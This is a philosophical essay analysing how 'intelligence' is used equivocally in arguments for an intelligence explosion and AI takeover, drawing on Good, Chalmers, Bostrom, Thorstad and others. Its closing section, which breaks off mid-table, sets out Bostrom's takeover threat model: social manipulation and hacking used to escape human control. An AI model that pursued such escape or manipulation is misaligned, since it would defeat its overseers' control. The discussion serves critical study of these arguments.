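# What "intelligence" means in arguments about superintelligent AI

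## Five abilities that go by the name of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that people may one day build an artificial intelligence (AI) of this kind, that it could arrive quickly once machines do the designing, and that it could be dangerous. Critics have challenged every step. Some of the dispute is about facts, such as how fast AI research can go, but much of it is about the word "intelligence", which people on both sides use for several different abilities.

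The word "intelligence" has never had one agreed meaning. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, counts 71 definitions collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg: 18 from dictionaries, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Yudkowsky objected that the first two groups rely on human faculties without explaining how they work, so they are little help with a machine that lacks those faculties. In arguments about superintelligence, the word stands for at least five abilities: human-like reasoning, AI design skill, modelling people, language and forecasting.

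### The argument and the abilities it calls on

Defenders put the argument in many ways. Most versions have these four steps:

1. AI comes to surpass people in intelligence.
2. It can therefore design better AI than people can, the better AI can do the same again, and progress becomes very rapid.
3. The system that results can therefore outmanoeuvre people, including people who want to stop it.
4. Its goals may be harmful.

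Step one does not specify what AI surpasses people at. The evidence for this step usually comes from test scores, and many of the tests measure language or human-like reasoning.

Step two depends on one of the five abilities, skill at designing AI. The process is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes its classic form as a software loop in which AI designs better AI software, and the more capable AI that results designs better software still. Recent versions often name the ability explicitly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if AI systems can fully automate AI research and development, software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating, even on a fixed stock of hardware. Disputing this doesn't require a theory of intelligence. According to *The software intelligence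 explosion debate needs experiments*, some experts dispute it because new algorithms may get harder to find, or because software progress may depend on computing power, which is harder to scale up.

The third step, outmanoeuvring people, requires a different set of abilities. A system has to model its human opponents and forecast the results of its own moves, and it needs language if it works by persuasion or deceit. The fourth step is a claim about goals and doesn't directly require any of the five abilities. It relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The word "intelligence" can still cause confusion here, because a reader who takes it to mean "human-like reasoning" may expect a clever enough system to reject a foolish goal.

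So the argument changes abilities as it goes, and it matters that they can come apart.

Human-like reasoning is the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem from a few examples or hints, as people do when they learn the rules of a game by watching it. A logician can be very good at this and still be bad at guessing what her students are thinking.

AI design skill is the ability to improve AI systems by finding better algorithms, training data and training methods, and by running experiments to test which ideas work. Programs that automatically search through possible neural networks have found designs as good as human ones, though these programs cannot read a sentence.

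Modelling people means working out what others believe, want and intend, and using that to predict what they will do. A successful con artist has this ability but probably could not design a learning algorithm.

Language is the ability to understand what people say and write, and to produce appropriate speech or text in return. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, wrote fluent paragraphs but was poor at simple reasoning about what they described.

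Forecasting is the ability to predict future events accurately. A weather model can do this within its domain without having any language. People who know a field well may be worse at it than one would expect. *SSC Journal Club* (2016) reviews a study in which academics and laypeople predicted the results of experiments. The professors' average error was 169, compared with 187 for undergraduates and about 416 for random guessing. Averaging five undergraduates' predictions reduced the error to 115. The experts did about as well as everybody else at predicting which experimental conditions would beat which.

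The list leaves out some mental abilities, such as arithmetic, because no step of the argument depends on them. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay on how widely human abilities range, mentions child prodigies who multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that people once considered feats of memory and calculation hallmarks of human intelligence, but that these are now trivial for machines.

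### Equivocation and vagueness

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. A Texas State University page gives this example: noisy children are a headache, and aspirin cures a headache, so aspirin will cure noisy children. Each premise is true, but "headache" means a nuisance in the first and a pain in the head in the second. Philosophers disagree about what kind of mistake this is. Stoneham (2003), in *On equivocation*, argues that it is not a fallacy, and that a person who equivocates makes an epistemological error, not a logical one.

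A vague word can still keep the same sense throughout an argument. "Tall" is vague because no exact height divides tall people from the rest. Yet one can argue that tall people hit their heads on low beams, that a certain basketball player is tall, and that he should therefore duck under them. The argument works because "tall" has the same sense both times and the player is nowhere near the borderline. "Intelligence" is vague in this way too, and that alone does not weaken an argument about a machine that is far ahead of people.

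An argument can fail if the meaning of "intelligence" shifts between steps. Suppose someone shows that an AI surpasses people in language and human-like reasoning, and calls this surpassing them in intelligence. Suppose they then say that whatever surpasses people in intelligence can design better AI, which is plausible if "intelligence" includes skill at AI design. The conclusion that this AI can design better AI doesn't follow, because the first step didn't show that it has that skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that ambiguity makes it harder to check whether an argument is valid, because the argument may equivocate.

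There are two ways to repair the argument. One is to add the missing premise, that a system with enough language and human-like reasoning will also have AI design skill. This may well be true, but it needs its own evidence. The other is to let "intelligence" mean all five abilities from the start, as Bostrom's definition in effect does. This removes the equivocation but makes step one a much larger claim, which a high score on a reasoning test does little to establish.

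### Two definitions that do without the human parts

Some AI researchers have tried to define intelligence by what a system achieves, regardless of how it works. Legg and Hutter distilled ten well-known definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this definition mathematically.

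An agent, in their scheme, is anything that chooses actions: a program, an animal, a person pushing buttons. An environment takes in the actions and sends back observations, along with a reward, which is a number for how well things are going. One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up, sees the coins fall, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an agent that learns will notice and change its guess. Nearly any game, problem or test fits this mould. The measure is:

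$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out a total reward above 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
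- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, on some fixed reference computer. (The technical name is Kolmogorov complexity.)
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of description halves it.

The score is the sum of the agent's expected success in every possible environment, with simpler environments given more weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10.

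There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose weights that reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A sensible person continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits those four numbers perfectly gives 58 as the fifth.

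Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score on this measure because it succeeds in one fairly complex environment and fails in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would rank above it. Legg and Hutter note that if someone had changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless without human help. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer can run. Legg and Hutter do not know where humans would fall on the scale, and they allow that it might not be very high. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which attempts a practical version, therefore treats the original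 as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

For arguments about AI, the weights are the important part of the formula. Suppose there are two agents and two environments, one where the task is to design a better AI and one where it is to persuade people. Agent A scores 0.9 at design and 0.2 at persuasion, while Agent B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If design has a weight of 0.7 and persuasion 0.3, A gets 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 and B gets 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, so A is more intelligent. If the weights are reversed, A drops to 0.41 and B rises to 0.68, so B is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. B overtakes A when the weight on design falls below about 0.55, and no fact about the agents determines whether the weight should be above or below that figure.

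The exception is an agent that does better in both environments, which scores higher under any weights. Similarly, a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which outperforms people in virtually every domain, would count as more intelligent than people under almost any definition. But when a system's abilities are uneven, a score above the human one is very weak evidence about whether it can do what step two or step three of the argument requires.

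*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for Legg and Hutter's weights. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that Legg and Hutter's formula still works as a measure when $E$ is narrower than the set of all computable environments. It would measure AI design skill if $E$ contained only AI research tasks, and something closer to skill at modelling people if $E$ contained only negotiations. These scores would be more useful for the argument than the universal one, though it would be hard to call either a measure of intelligence.

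A disagreement about whether there is one thing to measure underlies the choice of weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two camps realists and pluralists. Realists think that intelligence is a single capacity which systems have in different degrees, and Legg and Hutter's formula relies on this assumption when it adds up results from unlike environments. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to its setting. The desert ant, for example, finds its way home by keeping track of distance and direction, which works very well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest. Oldenburg and colleagues report that realists worry most about superintelligence, while pluralists worry about separate threats in separate domains. They also acknowledge a problem with pluralism.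 If every strategy that works in its niche is intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes some species from others.

The other definition, which Yudkowsky proposed in October 2008, is that intelligence is optimization power (the ability to bring about the outcomes one prefers) divided by the resources used. Two chess programs that win equally often have the same optimization power at chess, but by this definition the one that examines a thousandth as many positions is more intelligent. According to *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky divides by resources because otherwise one is speaking of power and not yet of intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted the definition in 2012 in their case for an intelligence explosion. In *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Muehlhauser grants that it remains imprecise.

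It can also rank a less capable system above a more capable one. If one system scores 0.8 with 100 units of computing power and another scores 0.6 with 10, the second counts as more than seven times as intelligent (0.06 per unit against 0.008), even though it achieves less. The ratio matters in step two, since progress on a fixed stock of hardware means getting more from the same machines. It is irrelevant to step three, because being outwitted by a machine has much the same consequences for people however much electricity the machine uses.

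Both definitions describe instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding effective means to any given goal. They drop the human parts of the older definitions and do not single out any of the five abilities.

### The substitution test

*The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by XiXiDu on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, offers a simpler test. It is adapted from Yudkowsky's attack on the word "emergence", which *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence* dates to August 2007. The test is to delete "intelligence" from a sentence that uses it as an explanation and see whether the sentence loses any meaning. For example, the claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology becomes the claim that it will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology. Another version replaces "intelligence" with "magic", so that superhuman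 magic will let the AI use the internet to gain physical manipulators. XiXiDu thought the altered sentences conveyed exactly as much as the originals, and therefore that the word had explained nothing.

Commenters on the post objected to this. Yvain compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or competitors who weren't trying, and saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out bigger armies, better weapons and luck. Both are explanations, though not the deepest available. Another commenter noticed that deletion works only because the example already names the method. If the claim is that the AI will take over by some means nobody can foresee, we need a name for whatever enables it to find one of the few unforeseeable moves that work.

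Both replies seem right, but a third commenter raised a difficulty that limits the first. Among generals of equal skill, one in sixteen will win four even battles in a row by chance. To explain a general's victories by his intelligence, we need some evidence of it other than the victories. XiXiDu answered in *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'* that the concept of intelligence is too vague for estimating how likely or how large an AI's advantage would be. He compared it to the word "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts, which the writers inserted wherever the plot needed rescuing, leaving consultants to fill in the details.

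Deleting the word is therefore too blunt a test by itself. It works better with the option of replacing the word with a named ability and checking whether the sentence is still informative and plausible. Step two is a good example. With "AI design", it becomes "An AI that surpasses people at AI design can design better AI than people can", which is certainly true but nearly empty, so the argument now depends on whether an AI does surpass people at AI design. With "language", the sentence is informative but doubtful. With "human-like reasoning", it is plausible but far from obvious, since AI research also takes computing power, experiments and engineering.

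A defender may decline to choose and substitute general intelligence, meaning competence across most of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Yvain argued for this by saying that a dog would make a terrible military general and also a terrible chess player, mathematician and chef, and that people did not evolve separate faculties for chess or submarine warfare. The substitution is fair, but it commits the defender to a claim about how abilities go together in machines, similar to the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores. That factor is a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests.

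The move from step two to step three is the hardest to defend under this test. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage that appears on Muehlhauser's website, retold the story as a comic-book plot: a genius AI works out revolutions in AI design, turns itself into a super-genius, then invents super-weapons and takes over the world. Hanson was mocking the story, and defenders would tell it differently. Still, it depends on skill at designing AI becoming skill at weapons, or at handling people, and the word "super-genius" hides that change by covering all of these abilities. The defenders' best reply is probably that a good enough designer of AI could design an AI that is good at those things too. That reply would work if design skill is all it takes, and if a machine can learn to read and predict people without long practice on them.

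## Good's argument from outthinking people to designing machines

The classic statement of steps one and two comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, made five claims in three sentences:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
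2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make.

Claim 1 is a definition that covers every intellectual activity. Given claim 2, the machine's skill at design follows from it, so there is no equivocation here. A machine that reasoned better than Einstein but designed machines worse than a competent engineer would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

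The definition doesn't establish whether such a machine will ever exist, or what will come before it. Machines are unlikely to overtake people at everything at once. Good wrote, in a line collected on organism.earth, that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people have it in imagination. If machines surpass people at AI design early, an explosion could begin before any machine is ultraintelligent. But machines could be ahead of people at most mental tasks for years without an explosion if AI design is among the last activities where they surpass us. Good's passage leaves open whether a machine that surpasses people in some activities will also be skilled at AI design.

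Claim 4 also needs a further argument, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers provides one in *The Singularity* (2010). If people built the machine, it is no better than the best machine people can design. Since it designs better than people do, it can design something better than that, and therefore better than itself. But this argument doesn't establish how much better each new machine will be, so Good's "unquestionably" looks too strong.

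As quoted on the e-book service Bookmate, claim 5 includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves this condition out. It concerns the machine's goals, which are the subject of step four.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's passage into a longer argument about three levels of machine. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers also calls AI++ superintelligence, though he defines it by distance along a single scale, while Bostrom's definition asks for a lead in virtually every domain. The argument is:

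1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. So there will be AI++, within centuries.

Each line has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build them.

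Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, or simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so he can set aside the objection that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything.

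Premise 2 relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation probably isn't, because past a certain point a better emulation is only a more faithful copy of the same brain.

An emulated human brain would have all five abilities at roughly the human level, because the original did. A system produced by machine learning might be far ahead in language and far behind in forecasting. Brain emulation is therefore the method most likely to produce all five abilities, but it is hard to extend, and the methods that are easy to extend might not produce them all. Chalmers replies that emulated brains, running fast or in large clusters, could help to find an extendible method. This may well be enough to defend premise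 2, but it doesn't establish which abilities the resulting system would have.

Premise 3 is Good's argument. Chalmers imagines a chain of systems in which each creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount. Enough steps of that size would reach any level of intelligence, so the argument depends on whether such a step is always possible.

### The proportionality thesis

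Chalmers's argument relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this view, a designer who is 10% more intelligent can design systems that are at least 10% more intelligent.

Small differences in the returns have large effects. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, intelligence reaches a hundred times its starting level in 49 generations. Chalmers also considers gains that halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Then intelligence never gets more than about 21% above its starting level.

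The thesis could also fail if there is an upper limit to intelligence, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious problem, but he expects that a 10% gain in ability would lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. For example, he says Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in design capacity over an average person, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He also points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

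The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the article, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). One respondent, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller increases converges to a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument rules out such increases by definition, since each step has a minimum size. This is correct, but it leaves open whether steps of that size will be available. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the responses focused on the thesis.

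Chalmers also reports a parody he heard from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher, who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". The argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would expect the explosion. Chalmers suggests two explanations: we may not be able to produce a superteacher at all, and a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, perhaps because their brains limit how much they can learn. A defender of Good can reply that AI design differs in both respects, but then the case depends mainly on facts about AI design rather than on the form of the argument.

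### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Some critics deny that there is any single property called intelligence, and others doubt that the correlations between human abilities will hold in machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without using the word. He replaces intelligence with two capacities:

- G is a self-amplifying capacity. A system with more of it has a proportionately greater (or even greater) ability to create systems that have it.
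- H is a capacity that we care about, such as the ability to do science, make weapons or bring about peace. H rises with G, though it need not rise in proportion.

In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. If people can create systems that program better than they do, and programming ability is self-amplifying, then G will explode. If H is linked to G in the right way, H will explode too.

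He also gives a formal version. Let $G(a)$ be the amount of G that a system $a$ has, and let $G'(a)$ be the highest level of G in any system that $a$ could create. Two conditions make G self-amplifying, starting from us. People must be able to create something with more G than they have. And among the systems that descend from us, whenever $a$ has more G than $b$,

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

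In words, a system with 20% more G than another can create systems with at least 20% more G. Chalmers calls this strict tracking. If the first system that people create has $\delta$ times as much G as they do, then that system can create one with at least $\delta^2$ times as much, and the $n$th generation has at least

$$G(\text{AI}_n) \ge \delta^n\, G(\text{us}).$$

The condition on H, which Chalmers calls loose tracking, is weaker. It requires only that, for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it.

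This is the strongest reply to the charge of equivocation. Each ability now has its own letter, and a separate premise connects them. If G is AI design skill and H is modelling people, the explicit premise is that enough of the first brings the second. The conclusion follows from the premises whatever "intelligence" means, so a critic has to say which premise is false. Chalmers answered similarly in his 2012 reply to critics who thought that intelligence was really a matter of understanding, telling them to replace "intelligence" with "understanding" and run the argument again.

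But the restatement doesn't show that the premises are true. Chalmers says an explosion could fail to be interesting if programming ability rose sharply without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace. He calls this a correlation obstacle and says the extent of the correlations is a "substantive open question". For example, intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom.

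He has two reasons for optimism. One is that G and H need to correlate only in some type of system that people can build, since systems of that type could then create more of the same type. The other is that G can correlate with the capacity to create systems with H, rather than with H itself. In his example, a better designer is somewhat more likely to be able to create happy systems, even though it is not especially likely to be happier itself. This still assumes that design skill is enough to produce the other ability.

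### What the link between G and H has to be

An example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that G is AI design skill and H is skill at modelling people, and that both start at 1. G grows by half in each generation, so after ten generations it is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 times its starting level. What happens to H depends on the link:

| Generation | G | H, if proportional to G | H, if it grows as $G^{0.1}$ | H, if data cap it at 5 |
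|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1.18 | 5 |
| 7 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 1.33 | 5 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 1.5 | 5 |

If the machines' skill at modelling people ($H$) grows in proportion to their design skill ($G$), both are 58 times as high after ten generations. If $H = G^{0.1}$, $H$ grows by only 50% over the same ten generations. If $H$ is capped, it grows with $G$ until the fourth generation and then stops, because the system has learned all it can from the available records of how people behave.

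Chalmers's loose tracking excludes a cap on H, because a cap puts some levels of H out of reach however large G becomes. But it allows $H = G^{0.1}$, since H will eventually pass any level. A hundredfold increase in H takes 12 generations if H is proportional to G, and 114 if $H = G^{0.1}$. If a generation takes a month, the first takes one year and the second nine and a half. So both halves of Chalmers's conclusion can be true even if H grows too slowly to count as an explosion. An argument about danger needs to distinguish these cases, which the word "correlated" does not do.

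His point about creating systems with H helps in some of these cases. If H stalls because the designers have the wrong architecture for modelling people, they can build a different kind of system. If H stalls because nobody has the data, the new system will stall too, unless it can collect more. Collecting data about people takes time, since a machine can't observe how someone reacts to a letter until the letter arrives.

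### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the explosion in G itself. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come near the human level. But he challenges the assumption that growth will be very fast and stay that way through many rounds of self-improvement. Even exponential growth can be slow. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence takes almost 350 years.

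Thorstad first argues that the claim of such growth is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, so a few suggestive considerations in its favour are not enough. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad expects AI research to follow the same pattern even if AI systems do it, because the difficulty lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

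Chips, however, kept improving for four decades because the money and labour going into them grew fast enough to make up for the fall in productivity. An intelligence explosion would also increase research effort, since each generation of AI would supply more and better researchers. Its progress would depend on whether that effort grew faster than the difficulty, which a fall in productivity doesn't settle.

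Thorstad's other objections concern bottlenecks, physical limits and the returns to computing power. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest goes. For AI, the slow part might be building factories or generating electricity. Physical limits are already affecting chips, whose transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits make it harder to believe that intelligence will increase both greatly and quickly, though they do not rule out a large increase.

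Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad doubts that they did in any useful sense of the word.

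This objection is weaker than it looks because it depends on the units of measurement. The survey measured chess in Elo points, and a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers admits that his own side has the same problem, since if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, such as the logarithm of the first. He asks for a measure that fits our intuitions about who is more intelligent than whom. But intuition doesn't help much in deciding whether a chess program has become twice as good or a thousand times as good.

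Thorstad also objects that the comparison between Turing and an average person is a single case from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make, so it can't show that high returns will last. He adds that Chalmers equivocates between intelligence and design capacity. Chalmers uses an example that starts with a difference in design capacity to support a thesis that starts with a difference in intelligence. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

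Chalmers could try to avoid this by talking about design capacity throughout, as the version with G allows, but Thorstad thinks the Turing example would still fail. He argues that it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. He seems to be right about the example. The version with G avoids the equivocation, but it needs evidence that design capacity amplifies itself, and Turing is not good evidence for that. Measurements of how much AI research machines can now do would be better evidence. Thorstad has similar doubts about Bostrom's growth equation, which divides the effort put into improving a system by its recalcitrance, or resistance to improvement.

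### What would be exploding?

Even if growth is fast, there is still the question of what grows. In his blog post *The Betterness Explosion*, dated to June 2011 in Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson complained that "intelligence" in these arguments just means being better at everything mental. A comprehensive theory of intelligence would then be much the same as a comprehensive theory of betterness. He allowed that theories of betterness could exist but thought they were unlikely to add great power. People make cars, tea and cities better in thousands of unrelated ways, and nobody expects one insight to improve them all.

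One reader replied that the comparison is unfair because no common mechanism makes both cars and cups of tea better, whereas many kinds of intelligent behaviour may well share mechanisms, and improving these could raise performance in all of them. That is possible, and whether machines have such mechanisms is a factual question. Hanson's complaint works best against people who assume the answer. It is weaker against an argument about programming ability, which is much more specific than "betterness", though he could repeat it when the argument moves from programming to everything else.

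Hanson also argued, in one of the journal responses, that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to matter because intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that Hanson had ignored the timescale. Three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but not a gap like the one between a human and a mouse. The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that any measure of intelligence devised by people would be too human-centred to measure the right thing. Chalmers answered that it would at least measure something people care about, so an explosion in it would still be important.

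Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal measure with Legg, asked in 2012 what an intelligence explosion would be an explosion of. One possible answer is speed. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would keep the speed finite, but it could still become very high. According to Hanson's post *Hutter on Singularity*, Hutter was unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human rather than just faster at thinking, although he was sure there was plenty of room for improvement overall.

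In 2010, Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as separate, so being faster did not make a machine more intelligent. In his reply, he conceded that the boundary is hard to draw. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He wrote that such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, if not as far as we are above mice. He suggested separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and then stipulating which count as intelligence.

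The argument about danger depends more on which abilities improve than on the label. A thousandfold increase in speed helps a great deal with designing an algorithm on paper, but much less with an experiment that has to run for a month or with learning how people react to something that has never happened before.

Some recent versions of the argument are about technological progress instead of intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) holds that AI capable of accelerating research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies among the results. Hanson's complaint mostly does not apply here, since technological progress is easier to recognise than intelligence, though it is hard to quantify. Weapons are a technology, so faster research leads to them fairly directly. But an autocracy also needs people to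 obey it or fail to stop it, so the argument still has to connect skill at research to power over people.

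## Three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's Superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) extends Good and Chalmers's argument with an equation for how fast a machine could improve itself and a list of the skills it would need to take over the world. It defines superintelligence as outperforming people in "virtually all domains of interest", which is nearly as broad as Good's "all the intellectual activities".

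The book also has a looser, preliminary definition, which Bostrom concedes is vague. As the AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes it, superintelligences are intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many domains. A machine that beat the best minds at mathematics, chemistry, engineering and translation could meet this definition even if it were hopeless at persuading anyone. It would not meet the stricter definition, which requires superiority in "virtually all" domains.

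### The growth equation

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes Bostrom's growth equation as:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

- $I$ is the system's intelligence, and $dI/dt$ is how fast it is rising.
- $O$ is optimization power, which here means the effort that goes into improving the system. (Yudkowsky uses the same phrase for the ability to bring about preferred outcomes.)
- $R$ is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement.

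Suppose a team of researchers supplies a constant effort $\beta$, the system itself adds effort in proportion to its intelligence, $\alpha I$, and recalcitrance stays at a constant $k$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}.$$

At first, most of the improvement comes from the researchers, and progress is roughly steady. Once $\alpha I$ is larger than $\beta$, a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the system. Each gain then speeds up the next, and growth is close to exponential.

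A different assumption about recalcitrance gives a very different result. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works out what happens if it is constant or falling, and Benthall considers what happens if it rises. The table leaves out the researchers and starts $I$ at 1, with $\alpha$ also equal to 1:

| Time | $I$, if recalcitrance rises in proportion to $I$ | $I$, if recalcitrance is constant | $I$, if recalcitrance falls as $1/I$ |
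|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 11 | 22,026 | none (infinite at time 1) |

If recalcitrance rises, intelligence grows linearly, which is not an explosion. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time, so the assumption of falling recalcitrance would have to fail before then.

Benthall complains that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance. But *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, reconstructs the argument for a fast takeoff with an explicit premise that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. A commenter on the post doubted that the book's examples of very low recalcitrance in algorithms show low recalcitrance in the relevant sense. Thorstad's evidence that ideas become harder to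 find is a reason to expect something nearer the first column, though it does not settle how steeply recalcitrance would rise.

Bostrom also gives no units for $I$, so it is unclear what it measures. For growth to be exponential, a rise in $I$ has to increase the effective effort that goes into improving the system, so $I$ has to be AI design skill or something that closely tracks it. Benthall similarly argues that an intelligence explosion requires ability only in domains that concern improving intelligence. If $I$ is AI design skill, the equation makes sense, but it predicts a machine that is extremely good at designing AI, which is not yet a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

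### The six superpowers

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, summarises what each is for. The last column of the table shows which of the five abilities each superpower draws on.

| Superpower | What it is for | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the AI's own intelligence | AI design skill |
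| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition | Forecasting, modelling people |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, influencing what people do | Modelling people, language |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control | Human-like reasoning, plus programming |
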